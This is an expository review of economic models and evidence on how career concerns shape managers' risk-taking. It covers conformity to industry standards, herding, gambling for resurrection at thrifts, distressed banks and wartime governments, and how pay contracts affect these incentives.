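Whether private knowledge leads to too little or too much risk depends mainly on what happens to the reputation of someone who declines a project. An agent with a doubtful project prefers not to invest in Holmström's example, where declining leaves her reputation unchanged, but prefers to try in Chen's model, where declining lowers it. Declining can lower her reputation only if evaluators see the choice and believe that able agents choose differently. Fu and Li point out that in a 1995 model by Jeffrey Zwiebel, managers know their own ability but nobody can see whether they innovate, and they may resist good innovations.

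Risk-taking also depends on what evaluators mean by ability. *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models experts whose ability lies in judging projects rather than carrying them out. In the model, well-regarded experts recommend risky projects less often as their reputation improves, provided that failures reveal enough about their ability compared with successes.

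Excessive risk can also arise when nobody knows the agent's ability. In Citci and Inci's *The Masquerade Ball of the CEOs and the Mask of Excessive Risk* (2012), a firm dismisses any chief executive who seems below average. An executive may therefore take large risks to make profit a less reliable sign of her ability, so that a middling profit looks like an able executive's bad luck. Her motive is to keep her job, as it is in gambling for resurrection.

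*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) makes the usual assumption that agents don't know their own talent, so they have no reason to signal it. Chen thinks this is plausible for employees whose organization monitors them closely and evaluates them often, but less plausible for the self-employed and others who work at arm's length, or for experienced people who have had time to learn how good they are. Experienced people know more about their talent than evaluators do only if the evaluators haven't seen the same record.

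The least promising projects that people accept also help show whether they are taking too little or too much risk. In Holmström's example, a manager using a cutoff of 0.5 accepts only projects that earn at least 0.25 on average, so even her weakest project is profitable. In Chen's model, the weakest project an agent accepts is worse for the principal than the safe alternative. The average return on all accepted projects could be high in both cases, so it is a poor way to tell them apart.

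## Why average managers copy the industry standard

In the models so far, evaluators judge a manager by her own results alone. Most real evaluators also look at how her peers did in the same year. Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) showed that this comparison can lead most managers to keep using the project or method that most of their peers use (the industry standard), even when an innovation is better. Very able and very weak managers are more likely to innovate than average ones.

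### Zwiebel's premises

Managers in the model know more about their own ability than evaluators do. Managers' results also depend on luck, and those who use the same method share some of that luck. If most supermarket chains buy from the same suppliers, for example, a bad harvest hurts them all. An evaluator can allow for the harvest by comparing each manager's profits with those of the rest of the industry. Economists call this relative performance evaluation.

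The comparison is less accurate for a manager who has found new suppliers. Her luck differs from her peers', so their results don't help evaluators work out how much of her result was luck. As Fu and Li noted, evaluators in the model can't even see that she has innovated.

The last premise is that a manager's pay drops abruptly if her apparent performance falls below a retention threshold, for instance because the firm dismisses her.

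Zwiebel assumes that the innovation stochastically dominates the standard, meaning that it is at least as likely as the standard to reach any profit target the owners might set. Owners who prefer more profit to less should therefore choose it, however much they dislike risk. Rasmusen's firm rejects innovations because the evidence for them is too weak, but in Zwiebel's model there is no doubt that the innovation is better.

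### An illustration with three managers

The following numbers are a simplified illustration, not Zwiebel's own model. The firm dismisses any manager whose estimated ability is below 0. Luck has a standard deviation of about 0.8 on both projects, and the innovation adds 0.2 to every result.

Comparing a manager who uses the standard with her peers removes the luck they share and leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing a lone innovator with her peers leaves in all of her own luck and subtracts luck she didn't share, so her error has a standard deviation of 1. If errors are normally distributed, the chances of dismissal are as follows.

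| Manager's ability | Chance of dismissal with the standard | Chance of dismissal with the innovation | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 62% | Innovation |
| 1 | 2.3% | 11.5% | Standard |
| 4 | Almost 0 | About 0.001% | Innovation |

The manager with an ability of 1 is good enough to keep her job, and an accurate comparison will nearly always show it. If she innovates, the comparison becomes less accurate, and she is about five times as likely to lose her job through bad luck. The weakest manager wants a less accurate comparison because an accurate one would expose her. The most able manager is so far above the threshold that the larger error hardly matters, so she innovates to get the extra 0.2.

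A manager with an ability of 0.2 faces the same risk of dismissal whether he innovates or follows the industry standard. Above that ability, innovating is riskier. The extra risk peaks at 10 percentage points for an ability of about 0.75, then shrinks. Suppose every manager would accept up to one extra percentage point of dismissal risk for the benefit of a better result. Managers with abilities between roughly 0.2 and 2.1 will then keep the standard.

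All three managers would produce better results for the firm if they innovated. When the weak manager innovates, the firm gains 0.2 this year, but the chance that it keeps her rises from 16% to 38%.

### Why this manager wants an accurate test

Holmström's manager avoids projects that reveal her ability, whereas Zwiebel's average manager chooses the project that reveals more about hers. This is partly because the two managers differ in what they know about their own ability.

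Suppose abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and evaluators can now see who innovates. They correctly account for each result's accuracy and dismiss anyone whose estimated ability is below 0. A manager who knows nothing about her own ability has a 13% chance of dismissal with the standard and 10% with the innovation, so she prefers the innovation, which reveals less about her ability, as Holmström's manager does. If she knows her ability is exactly 1, her chance of dismissal is 0.6% with the standard and 2% with the innovation, so she prefers the standard. This calculation ignores anything evaluators might infer from the choice itself.

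Lukyanov predicts less caution in fields where the safe option already reveals a lot about ability, but in Zwiebel's model, average managers stick to the industry standard more firmly when it reveals more. Which prediction applies to a field may therefore depend on how well people there know their own ability.

### Shared luck and shared talent

Comparing a manager with her peers assumes that they share luck but not talent. Colleagues often have the same schooling and training, so a peer's success may mean that the whole group is talented. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* studies ratings for such groups. A colleague's good result makes a worker look more talented, but it also makes the worker's own good result weaker evidence of effort.

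Suppose, in the simplest case, that two managers' talent and luck are normally distributed, each with the same variance for both managers. An evaluator who applies Bayes' rule should then mark a manager down for her peer's success only if the two managers' luck is more closely correlated than their talent. If their talent is more closely correlated, the peer's success should raise her reputation. Zwiebel's argument therefore fits managers at different firms in one market better than colleagues recruited and trained by the same firm.

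Firms also disagree about whether to rank employees against each other. Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from the practice by the mid-2010s, partly to avoid penalizing talented people in strong groups. Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such practices since 2022 to raise performance standards.

### When many managers innovate

The standard is attractive because many people use it, so its advantage shrinks as people leave. Suppose users of the innovation share as much luck with each other as users of the standard do, and evaluators compare every manager with the average of all her peers. The table shows what happens to the manager with an ability of 1.

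| Share of peers who innovate | Chance of dismissal with the standard | Chance of dismissal with the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 21.2% | 2.3% |

An average manager is safer innovating once about 38% of her peers have done so. If everyone innovates, her chance of dismissal is the same as it was when everyone used the standard, and every firm gets a better result. But each average manager would rather wait for others to go first, so an industry can keep using a method that everyone in it knows to be worse. Very able and very weak managers may innovate first, but if there are too few of them to reach that share, the average managers won't follow. A trade association or a regulator could help by getting many firms to switch together.

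### When dismissal is gradual

A sharp threshold makes the average manager fear a noisy result. In practice, she may not know exactly where the threshold is, and the firm may also consider other things. If the threshold in the illustration varied unpredictably with a standard deviation of 1, the manager with an ability of 1 would face an 18.6% chance of dismissal with the standard and 19.8% with the innovation. With a standard deviation of 2, her chance of dismissal would be 31.4% with the standard and 29.6% with the innovation, because the innovation's extra 0.2 would then matter more than its extra error.

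*Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) measured how dismissal depends on performance among 453 managers of American share funds in the early 1990s. It counted a manager as dismissed if he or she lost the fund and either left fund management or moved to a smaller fund, which happened to about 15% of managers a year. Among younger managers, the risk of dismissal fell steeply as returns rose towards the level expected for the fund's market risk, but higher returns than that made little further difference.

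The curve is smoother than Zwiebel's sudden drop, but it has a similar effect. A young manager near the bend loses more security from a bad year than she gains from a good one, so she has reason to avoid returns that differ from the market's. The weakest managers would gamble only if the curve flattened out again at very poor returns, where dismissal is nearly certain anyway, and the steep fall doesn't show that it does.

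### Copying to share the blame

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) gives a different reason for imitation. In its model, each manager has some private information about which choice is better but doesn't know for sure. A manager may ignore her own information and copy an earlier manager's decision because she will look less able if she disagrees.

Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Smart managers receive useful information about it and others receive noise. Nobody knows who is smart, including the managers themselves. Evaluators see both choices and later learn whether the investment was good. Smart managers study the same evidence, so they tend to reach the same conclusion and make the same mistakes.

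Suppose half of managers are smart and half of investments are good. Smart managers all receive the same signal, which is right 60% of the time, while the other managers' signals are no better than a coin toss. The second manager starts with a reputation of 0.5. If evaluators assume that each manager follows her own signal, the second manager's reputation changes as follows.

| Second manager's choice | Result | Her reputation afterwards |
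|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | Both right | 0.62 |
| Same as the first manager's | Both wrong | 0.57 |
| Different | She is right | 0.40 |
| Different | She is wrong | 0.27 |

When even smart managers are often wrong, a manager's reputation is better if she and another manager are both wrong than if she alone is right. Two smart managers would never disagree, so disagreement is strong evidence that at least one of them isn't smart, while a single result reveals little about either. If smart managers were right 80% of the time, the ranking would reverse. The probability that she is smart would be 0.53 if she alone were right and 0.46 if both were wrong. Being wrong alone would still be much the worst outcome, at 0.13.

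Suppose the first manager invests and the second receives a bad signal. Declining would lower the second manager's reputation to 0.33 on average, so she invests. Evaluators come to expect this and learn nothing from her choice, so her reputation stays at 0.5.

Her firm can lose money from this. Suppose the investment makes $10 million when it is good and loses $12 million when it is bad. Given only the first manager's good signal, it earns $100,000 on average. The second manager's bad signal cancels out the good one, so she invests despite an expected loss of $1 million.

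### Copying without correlated errors

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required smart managers to make correlated mistakes. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that it usually doesn't. The result requires correlated mistakes in the example only because good and bad investments are equally common there.

Suppose that smart managers' errors are unrelated and 52% of investments are good. If the first manager's signal is good and the second's is bad, the second manager still thinks the investment is 52% likely to be good. She wants evaluators to think her signal was right, so she invests as though it had been good. Correlated errors strengthen this motive because they let her share the blame. In some cases, managers copy only if errors are correlated, such as when the two managers are judging unrelated investments and the second learns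 nothing about hers from the first manager's choice.

This kind of copying is less likely when some managers have private evidence that they are promising. With the numbers in the first example, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that a promising second manager will copy only if her chance of being smart is below about 0.67. The limit falls to about 0.505 if smart managers' errors are unrelated. Above the limit, she can gain by contradicting the first manager, since this shows that she trusts her own information.

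Less promising managers then also have a reason to disagree, to pass for promising ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the result "antiherding". In their model, unpromising managers sometimes contradict a predecessor when following would be better.

The same can happen when evaluators value quick learning. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) describes a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in which a manager who wants to appear to learn fast gives too much weight to private information at first and later becomes reluctant to revise earlier decisions. Career concerns therefore lead to conformity only if evaluators don't treat an unusual choice as a sign of talent.

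### Copying for information or under pressure

People also copy each other when nobody is judging their ability. In an informational cascade, a person learns so much from other people's choices that her own information no longer affects her decision. Suppose two managers have each invested after receiving a good signal, and a third, whose signal is equally reliable, receives a bad one. Two good signals outweigh one bad one, so the third manager should invest even if the money is her own. Later managers learn nothing from her choice, so they are in the same position and also invest.

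Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, point out that such cascades are fragile. Everyone understands that the crowd is relying on a few early signals, so a small piece of public news can reverse its choice. Managers who copy to protect their reputations might not respond to the same news if they expected their peers to ignore it.

Hirshleifer and Teoh also distinguish imitation from clustering, in which people respond separately to the same outside cause, such as a fall in interest rates. They list several other reasons people act alike, including penalties for being different and products that become more useful as more people adopt them. A leader in a contest may also copy a rival to protect its lead. AI developers that adopt each other's safety rules could have any of these motives.

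Regulation and shareholder pressure can make firms alike even if managers don't care about their own reputations. Virginia Tech's *Executive pay is starting to look the same everywhere* (2025) describes Felipe Cabezón's research on how executive pay plans are becoming more similar. Disclosure rules, shareholder votes on pay and the firms that advise shareholders how to vote may push companies towards one model, although Cabezón argues that different companies need different plans. A company risks criticism for its pay plan before anyone knows how well the plan works. In Zwiebel's model, by contrast, evaluators can't see the manager's choice, so they can punish only a poor result.

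### Data that would separate the two models

Zwiebel's model and Scharfstein and Stein's both predict that managers will choose what their peers choose, so we can't tell which model is right from similar behaviour alone, but their other predictions differ.

| Observation | Zwiebel | Scharfstein and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| What managers who copy privately believe | The innovation is better | Their own information may favour the other choice |
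| Who copies | Managers of average ability | Managers who know little about their own ability |
| Evaluators get a better benchmark for innovators | More managers innovate | Little change |
| Managers can't see earlier choices | They still use a standard they already know | They stop copying |
| Two managers have equally poor relative results, but only one made an unusual choice | Equal risk of dismissal | Greater risk for the manager who made the unusual choice |

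Chevalier and Ellison found that among young fund managers with similar performance, those whose mix of industries or level of risk was further from the average for similar funds were more likely to lose their jobs. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios than older ones. A penalty for being different, separate from any penalty for poor performance, is closer to Scharfstein and Stein's model than to Zwiebel's. But a fund company may also dismiss a manager for straying from the investment style it promised clients. The age difference may not be permanent. In more recent years, closer scrutiny has fallen mainly on experienced managers, and inexperienced managers no longer take less risk than they do.

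Other evidence on fund managers is closer to Zwiebel's pattern. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports that managers who had done much better or much worse than their peers were more likely than those in the middle to increase their risk relative to peers. However, past performance is only a rough guide to what managers privately know about their ability, and those who had done badly may simply have been trying to save their jobs.

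*Playing It Safe* examines large American firms between 2006 and 2017 that tied executives' pay to the performance of chosen peers. The firms imitated those peers' strategies, and did so more when the performance-related award was larger. This suggests that the choice of benchmark matters, but the incentive was a written pay contract rather than a reputation. According to the study, the firms imitated their peers because such contracts draw executives' attention to them, which could happen even if executives did not fear a noisy comparison.

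These studies use records of performance, pay and portfolios, which don't show what managers thought of the options they turned down. The most useful new data would be confidential forecasts that managers made before choosing, matched with the order of their choices and with later dismissals. Zwiebel's explanation would fit better if managers who kept the standard had forecast better results from the innovation, and had kept the standard even without seeing what others chose that year. Scharfstein and Stein's would fit better if managers who chose later had forecasts as varied as those of managers who chose first, but made less varied choices.

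## Gambling for resurrection by agents about to lose their position

The average manager in Zwiebel's model copies her peers to protect her job. A manager who expects to lose her job has much less to protect, and may take a risk that she would refuse if her job were secure.

An agent gambles for resurrection only if she would lose her position by taking the safe course, a lucky result would save it, and other people would bear much of the loss if the gamble failed.

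Suppose a manager keeps her job only if her results for the year are at least 0. She can leave her results as they are or take a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 12 and an 80% chance of losing 20. The gamble loses 13.6 on average (0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 20).

| Results so far | Results after a win | Results after a loss | Chance of keeping the job if she plays safe | Chance of keeping the job if she gambles |
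|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −3 | −35 | 0% | 0% |
| −10 | 2 | −30 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 17 | −15 | 100% | 20% |
| 25 | 37 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The gamble affects her job only in the two middle rows. At −10 it is her only chance of keeping her job, and at 5 she refuses it. The firm loses 13.6 on average in every row.

The third condition determines how much the job must be worth to her. If her pay gives her 5% of the firm's gains and losses, the gamble costs her 0.68 on average. It also gives her a 20% chance of keeping the job, so at −10 she gambles if the job is worth more than 3.4. If she bore the whole loss herself, the job would have to be worth more than 68.

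These gambles don't always look desperate. A manager at −1 would take a project with a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of losing 30. The project loses 1.2 on average, but nine times in ten she keeps her job and the firm sees only a small profit.

### Speculating before any bad result

An agent may have reason to gamble before anyone knows she is in trouble. In Citci and Inci's model, the chief executive doesn't know her own ability and takes large risks to avoid looking below average and losing her job. Suppose able executives contribute 4 to profit, less able ones contribute 2, and the two types are equally common. If the chief executive chooses a project with a certain return, profit reveals her ability exactly, and she has a 50% chance of dismissal.

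She could instead choose a project that adds 1 with a probability of 40% and subtracts 1 with a probability of 60%. A profit of 5 would show that she is able, and a profit of 1 that she is less able. A profit of 3 could come from an able executive with bad luck (30% of all cases) or a less able one with good luck (20%), so the firm would keep her. She would then lose her job only if she is less able and unlucky, which happens 30% of the time. The project loses the firm 0.2 on average.

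*Managerial Career Concerns and Risk Management* (Nam, Wang and Zhang, 2008) also links risk-taking to how secure managers feel in their jobs. Managers can hedge, which reduces the firm's risk, or speculate, which increases it. Those with poor reputations have the most reason to worry about keeping their jobs, and they are the most likely to speculate early in their careers. This motive fades later, when they have less of a career left to worry about. Highly reputable managers neither hedge nor speculate at first, but may start to hedge after poor early results. Poor results can therefore increase or reduce a manager's risk-taking, depending on how much reputation she has left.

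### Leaders in failing wars

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied the idea to heads of government who take their countries into foreign conflicts. A leader usually knows far more than the voters about whether a war is worth fighting. Voters can't easily judge the decision, so they keep or remove the leader according to how the war turns out. The threat of removal deters reckless leaders, but voters sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

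Suppose an intervention has a 70% chance of gaining the country 10 and a 30% chance of losing it 10, for an average gain of 4. A leader who cares only about staying in office, and who is secure if she does nothing, will refuse it because it would add a 30% chance of removal. The rule that restrains a reckless leader therefore makes this leader too passive.

Now suppose a leader has already gone to war and the war is going badly. A settlement would leave the country at −10, and voters would then remove her. If she fights on, she faces the gamble in the table. A well-informed public would want to stop the war, but she continues it because she would lose office if she settled.

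Voters could remove this incentive if the leader believed their promise to forgive her for settling, but she would have little reason to. Goemans and Fey (2008) point out in *Risky but Rational* that voters would be better off if they could commit to not punishing leaders who start from a bad position. Once the bad outcome arrives, however, voters have no reason to keep the leader.

In Goemans and Fey's own model, leaders gamble even though the public knows as much as they do. A leader needs a majority of her supporters to stay in office, and each is more likely to back her if the war turns out better. Suppose she has 51 supporters who decide independently, each with a 40% probability of backing her. She then has about a 7% chance of a majority. A gamble with equal odds of moving the 40% to 30% or 50% raises her chance to about 25%, because she almost never survives at 30% but survives half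 the time at 50%. A leader who starts at 60% has about a 93% chance, and a gamble with equal odds of 50% or 70% would lower it to about 75%. Two leaders with the same temperament may therefore choose differently because one is closer to losing office.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the First World War. By then they doubted that Germany could win on land. They had refused to share power with the working classes, so they needed territory and reparations to reward the public for its sacrifices. They feared that a peace without these gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders expected to win eventually, and could reward the public by extending the vote. They knew about the submarine threat but did not offer Germany terms that might have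 averted it.

The historical evidence shows that Germany's rulers feared for their position and thought an ordinary peace would not save it. It is less clear that the submarine campaign was a bad bet for Germany as a whole. Leaders who thought defeat was otherwise inevitable might have taken the same risk for the country's sake. Goemans and Fey present the case as a demonstration of the mechanism rather than a statistical test. Such a test would require detailed information about what leaders expected and wanted.

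### American savings institutions in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used deposits to fund long-term mortgages, mostly at fixed interest rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old loans. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), 415 thrifts with total assets of $220 billion were insolvent but still open at the end of 1982. A separate government fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), insured their deposits.

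An insolvent thrift with insured deposits meets all three conditions. Suppose it owes depositors 100 and has assets worth 90. If the government closes it, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 10. If it stays open and takes the gamble in the table, the owners have a 20% chance of ending up with 2, an average gain of 0.4. The insurer pays nothing if the gamble succeeds but 30 if it fails, so its average payout rises from 10 to 24. Because the depositors are insured, they have no reason to withdraw their money, even if the thrift gambles with it.

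Thrifts could take such gambles because regulators let them stay open, a policy known as forbearance. Between 1980 and 1982, regulators lowered the minimum net worth for thrifts from 5% to 3% of insured accounts. They also loosened accounting rules, which made many thrifts look healthier than they were. Meanwhile, Congress allowed thrifts to make new kinds of loans and investments.

The economist Edward Kane argued that the regulators were gambling too. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) described Congress and FSLIC as short-sighted agents of the taxpayer who had split the industry into "the living and the living dead". In *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, Kane and Yu (1994) noted that lenient accounting spared FSLIC from recording the losses it faced, which protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. Closing the "zombie"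 thrifts would have exposed the losses at once. Keeping them open left a chance that a fall in interest rates might erase the losses, and taxpayers would pay if that didn't happen.

Lack of money also gave officials a simpler reason to wait. The FDIC's history cites an estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times FSLIC's reserves. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates returned to normal. Kane's criticism partly addresses the lack of money, because he also blamed Congress for refusing to give FSLIC the resources it needed.

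Thrifts stood to lose if interest rates rose, but their gains if rates fell were limited because borrowers could repay their mortgages early and take out cheaper ones. Rates fell after 1982, and some thrifts recovered, but by the later 1980s the main problem was bad loans and investments, particularly in commercial property. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

Most of the insolvent thrifts did not recover. Kane and Yu cite research on 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982. Sixty-eight were solvent again by 1987, some only because they had raised outside capital. Another 92 had merged or closed, and 77 were still insolvent. Ramon DeGennaro and James Thomson, in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (1992), followed thrifts that already fell short of capital standards at the end of 1979, including those that later recovered. DeGennaro and Thomson estimated that delay cost $6 billion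 to $12 billion more than prompt action would have.

These figures show that waiting was expensive, but not that thrifts deliberately took bad risks. *Troubled savings and loan institutions* compares behaviour more directly across 300 large thrifts, only 13% of which had recovered by the end of 1989. In the early 1980s, the thrifts that recovered had operated much like those that eventually failed, but by the middle of the decade they were minimizing risk while the others pursued risky strategies.

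The −10 example predicts this if the first group had climbed back above the line and the second had not. But the first group may have recovered because it avoided risk. Some thrifts in the second group may also have had bad managers who would have taken the same risks at a healthy firm.

George Benston and Mike Carhill used thrifts' financial reports for 1985 to 1989 and reached a more favourable conclusion about forbearance. They argued that many troubled thrifts had chosen not to take excessive risks, and that helping them recover had been profitable for taxpayers. Kane and Yu used the same reports but estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts, and found that the cost of delay had grown on average, though not in every year. That result challenges Benston and Carhill's conclusion about taxpayers more than their observation that many thrifts avoided excessive risks, since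 a minority of reckless thrifts could have caused much of the loss.

### Distressed firms that become more cautious

Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, examined American banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014 and found that distressed banks generally reduced their risk instead of gambling. Many economists have treated gambling as the normal response of a bank in trouble, and the three quote a 2004 paper's description of it as one of the "typical behaviors for banks experiencing financial distress".

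A later version, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, classifies a bank as distressed if it ranks in the bottom tenth both for capital and for a standard measure of distance from default. Being distressed raised a bank's chance of failing within three years by about 18 percentage points, from an average of about 2%.

In the year after they became distressed, banks cut their debt and their risk. Outside a crisis, their ratio of capital to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points. They closed branches, cut staff and dividends, and raised new capital. Their earnings became steadier, and a smaller share of their loans was in default. Publicly traded banks behaved much like privately owned ones, although the shareholders of publicly traded banks could spread their risks more widely and so had more reason to gamble.

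Ben-David and his co-authors make three qualifications. A minority of distressed banks may have gambled even if the average one did not. Distressed banks might have cut risk further if the government had not protected them from losses. Banks may also have taken risks that don't show up in the data, although the authors think it unlikely that banks generally replaced visible risks with hidden ones.

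Their definition of distress also covers many banks that don't meet the first condition for gambling. About four in five distressed banks could expect to survive the next three years, so playing safe did not mean certain closure. Most were closer to the manager at 5 than to the manager at −10. The theory has more trouble explaining the banks that went on to fail. They too reduced their assets and staff and cut their dividends, although heavy losses left them with more debt relative to assets. But regulators may have forced some of these cuts, so the banks' behaviour may not show what their managers wanted.

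Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found that poor performance could make industrial firms more cautious as well. They studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995 and treated factory expansion as the risky choice, because demand for ships fluctuates widely and a shipyard is hard to sell. They compared each firm's return with an aspiration level based on its own past returns.

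When returns fell below this level, small shipbuilders expanded less, while large ones either expanded more or did not react. By the study's estimates, a return on equity 10 percentage points below the aspiration level reduced machinery by about 7% at the smallest firm (538 employees) but increased it by about 30% at the largest (78,104 employees).

Audia and Greve attribute the difference to what managers pay attention to. Managers of a small firm see a bad year as a step towards failure and try to avoid further losses. Managers of a large firm can survive several bad years, so they see the shortfall as a gap to close. In support, they found that expansion strained the finances of small shipbuilders more than those of large ones.

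The results contradict the claim that firms take more risk as they get closer to failure. They are consistent with the narrower account of gambling for resurrection, because a small shipbuilder that could survive by waiting had good reason not to gamble. The large firms were not gambling for resurrection when they expanded, since a bad year did not threaten their survival. Few of the firms reached the point where avoiding risk would have led to failure. Only one failed during the period, and another left the stock exchange.

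### Similar behaviour with other causes

People who chase losses also take more risk after doing badly, even when they have no job at stake. In prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, people compare results with a reference point, such as the status quo, and accept more risk when they are below it. A racetrack gambler may bet more after a losing day even though the money is her own and nobody will judge her.

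The two explanations predict different responses to a change in the dismissal rule. If the firm in the first example lowered its threshold from 0 to −15, the manager at −10 would keep her job by playing safe, so she would have no career reason to gamble. A manager chasing her losses would still have a reason to gamble, because she would still want to get back to 0.

Real cases often fit both a fear of losing one's job and a simple wish to recover losses. *Optimal Contracts with Hidden Risk* (Li and Williams, 2022) describes Matthew Taylor, a Goldman Sachs trader who had lost most of his profits for 2007 and faced a much smaller bonus. He secretly bet $8.3 billion on stock-market futures, and the bank lost $118.4 million closing the position. Taylor said he had wanted to improve his reputation and his bonus. His statement suggests a career motive, but it doesn't show whether he expected to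 lose his job or would have made the same bet just to recover his losses.

Shareholders can also gain from risk at their creditors' expense, even when the firm is solvent and its managers are secure. Suppose a firm owes 100 and has assets of 105. A gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 20 leaves the shareholders with either 25 or nothing, an average of 12.5 instead of 5. The creditors lose 15 if the gamble fails, or 7.5 on average. A manager who would lose her job if the firm went bankrupt would refuse this gamble, since it would give her a 50% chance of losing her job. At an insolvent thrift, by contrast, owners and managers may both want to gamble, so the thrift's losses don't show which of them was responsible.

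A manager may also persist with a failed project to hide a mistake. *Incentives for CEOs to Exit* (Inderst and Mueller, 2005) studies chief executives who know that the firm should change its strategy but may lose their jobs if they admit it. Such an executive gains from each extra year of silence, even if she knows that the strategy can't succeed, but she would gain nothing if the board could see everything she sees. An agent gambling for resurrection still has a reason to continue when everyone knows how bad things are, provided that a lucky result would save her and nobody can stop her. Forbearance could be used both to hide mistakes and to gamble, because it kept losses out of FSLIC's accounts while officials waited for interest rates to fall.

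### Closing failing firms earlier

The most direct remedy is to take decisions away from agents before they have nothing left to lose. Under Kane and Yu's benchmark rule, the government recapitalizes, sells, takes over or closes an institution as soon as the market value of its tangible assets no longer exceeds its debts. The thrift in the earlier example would then never have reached −10 while its owners were in control. A 1991 American law moved in this direction by requiring prompt action against banks and thrifts with too little capital. It also left regulators less freedom to gamble on a recovery themselves.

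Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks reduced their debts more after the law than before it. But the effect was weaker in 2005–2014, and they warn that other changes could explain the difference. Such a rule also needs an accurate measure of the firm's condition, which thrift regulators' own accounting rules did not provide.

A firm's owners can't apply the same remedy to a manager whose risks they can't see, so they have to rely on how they pay her.

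### Why the best contract may still allow gambling

In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi asked whether managers gamble simply because their pay is badly designed. In their model, a manager can secretly neglect her work and secretly gamble. To make her work, the owners must pay her more after a success, which also gives her a reason to gamble. They can't take money from her after a disaster, because her pay can't fall below zero.

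Suppose a manager will work only if a success pays her $100,000 more than an ordinary result. A gamble would raise her chance of success by 2 percentage points, which is worth $2,000 to her, but it would also add a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves her with nothing. She will refuse the gamble only if she has at least $200,000 to lose, so the owners must pay her that much even when the project earns nothing. If the project succeeds half the time without the gamble, her average pay is $250,000.

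If the owners let her gamble, they need to pay her only after a success, which costs $52,000 on average. Suppose a success earns the firm $1 million and a disaster costs it $10 million. The gamble then costs the firm $80,000 on average, while preventing it would cost $198,000 in extra pay, so the owners are better off letting her gamble. If disasters were rarer, they would have to pay her even more to refuse, because she would be less likely to suffer the penalty.

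Poor results make the problem worse in the longer version of the model. The owners promise the manager future pay and reduce the promise when results are bad, since otherwise she could neglect her work without penalty. In one example, gambling gains her 2 a year but brings a disaster at a rate of 5% a year, and in a disaster she would lose all the future pay she expects. She gambles whenever that pay is below 2 / 0.05 = 40. A run of bad luck can push it below 40 even if she has worked hard and the contract is the best one available to the owners.

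Unlike the manager at −10, who needs a lucky result to save her job, this manager gambles because she has too little left to lose. Both reach the point of gambling through poor results.

Owners can prevent gambling much more cheaply if they can recognize a disaster that tests everyone. A bank that survives a financial crisis while others fail was probably not gambling. If such a crisis has a 1% chance of occurring, the owners in the first example could promise the manager a $200,000 bonus for surviving it. The promise would give her enough to lose and cost only $2,000 on average. In the longer model, these bonuses reduce gambling, but the best contract still lets her gamble if results are bad enough.

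Li and Williams reach a similar conclusion for managers and owners who both dislike risk. One of their contracts includes a clawback, which takes away part of a manager's deferred pay after a large loss. But when the manager's share in the firm is small, the owner can do best by no longer trying to control risk and concentrating on preventing her from diverting money.

### Options, restricted stock and severance pay

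Severance pay can reduce gambling because the manager loses less if she is dismissed. Suppose the manager at −10 has a 5% share in the firm's results and her job is worth 10 to her. Without severance pay, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.68 = 1.32 to her. If the firm pays severance after any dismissal, it must offer at least 6.6 to stop her from gambling, because she would also receive the money after a failed gamble. If the firm can tell whether she gambled, it can pay only when she leaves without gambling, and 1.32 is enough.

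Severance pay also helps discourage an executive from hiding a failed strategy. Inderst and Mueller found that the best contract combines it with a base wage and stock options. The options are worth little if she carries on with a poor strategy, so the firm needs less severance pay to persuade her to speak up.

The same payment may encourage an executive whose job is secure to take the wrong risks. Laux (2015), in *Executive Pay, Innovation, and Risk-Taking*, studied a chief executive who must look for new ideas and then decide privately whether to pursue them. She keeps her job if she carries on as usual, but if she tries a new idea and the early results are poor, the board replaces her with someone who seems better suited to it. She may therefore reject good ideas, like the manager at 5. But if she has large stock option grants and doesn't much fear dismissal, she may pursue bad ideas.

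| Form of pay | What it corrects | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stock options | Too little effort to find new ideas | Large grants can lead to excessive risk |
| Restricted stock, which she can't sell until later | Excessive risk | It also rewards business as usual, so it gives her less reason to look for new ideas |
| Severance pay | Excessive caution | It makes ideas that will probably fail more attractive |

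Laux concludes that boards should combine options with restricted stock when executives can easily find another job and innovation matters most, and with severance pay when executives take too few risks because they fear dismissal.

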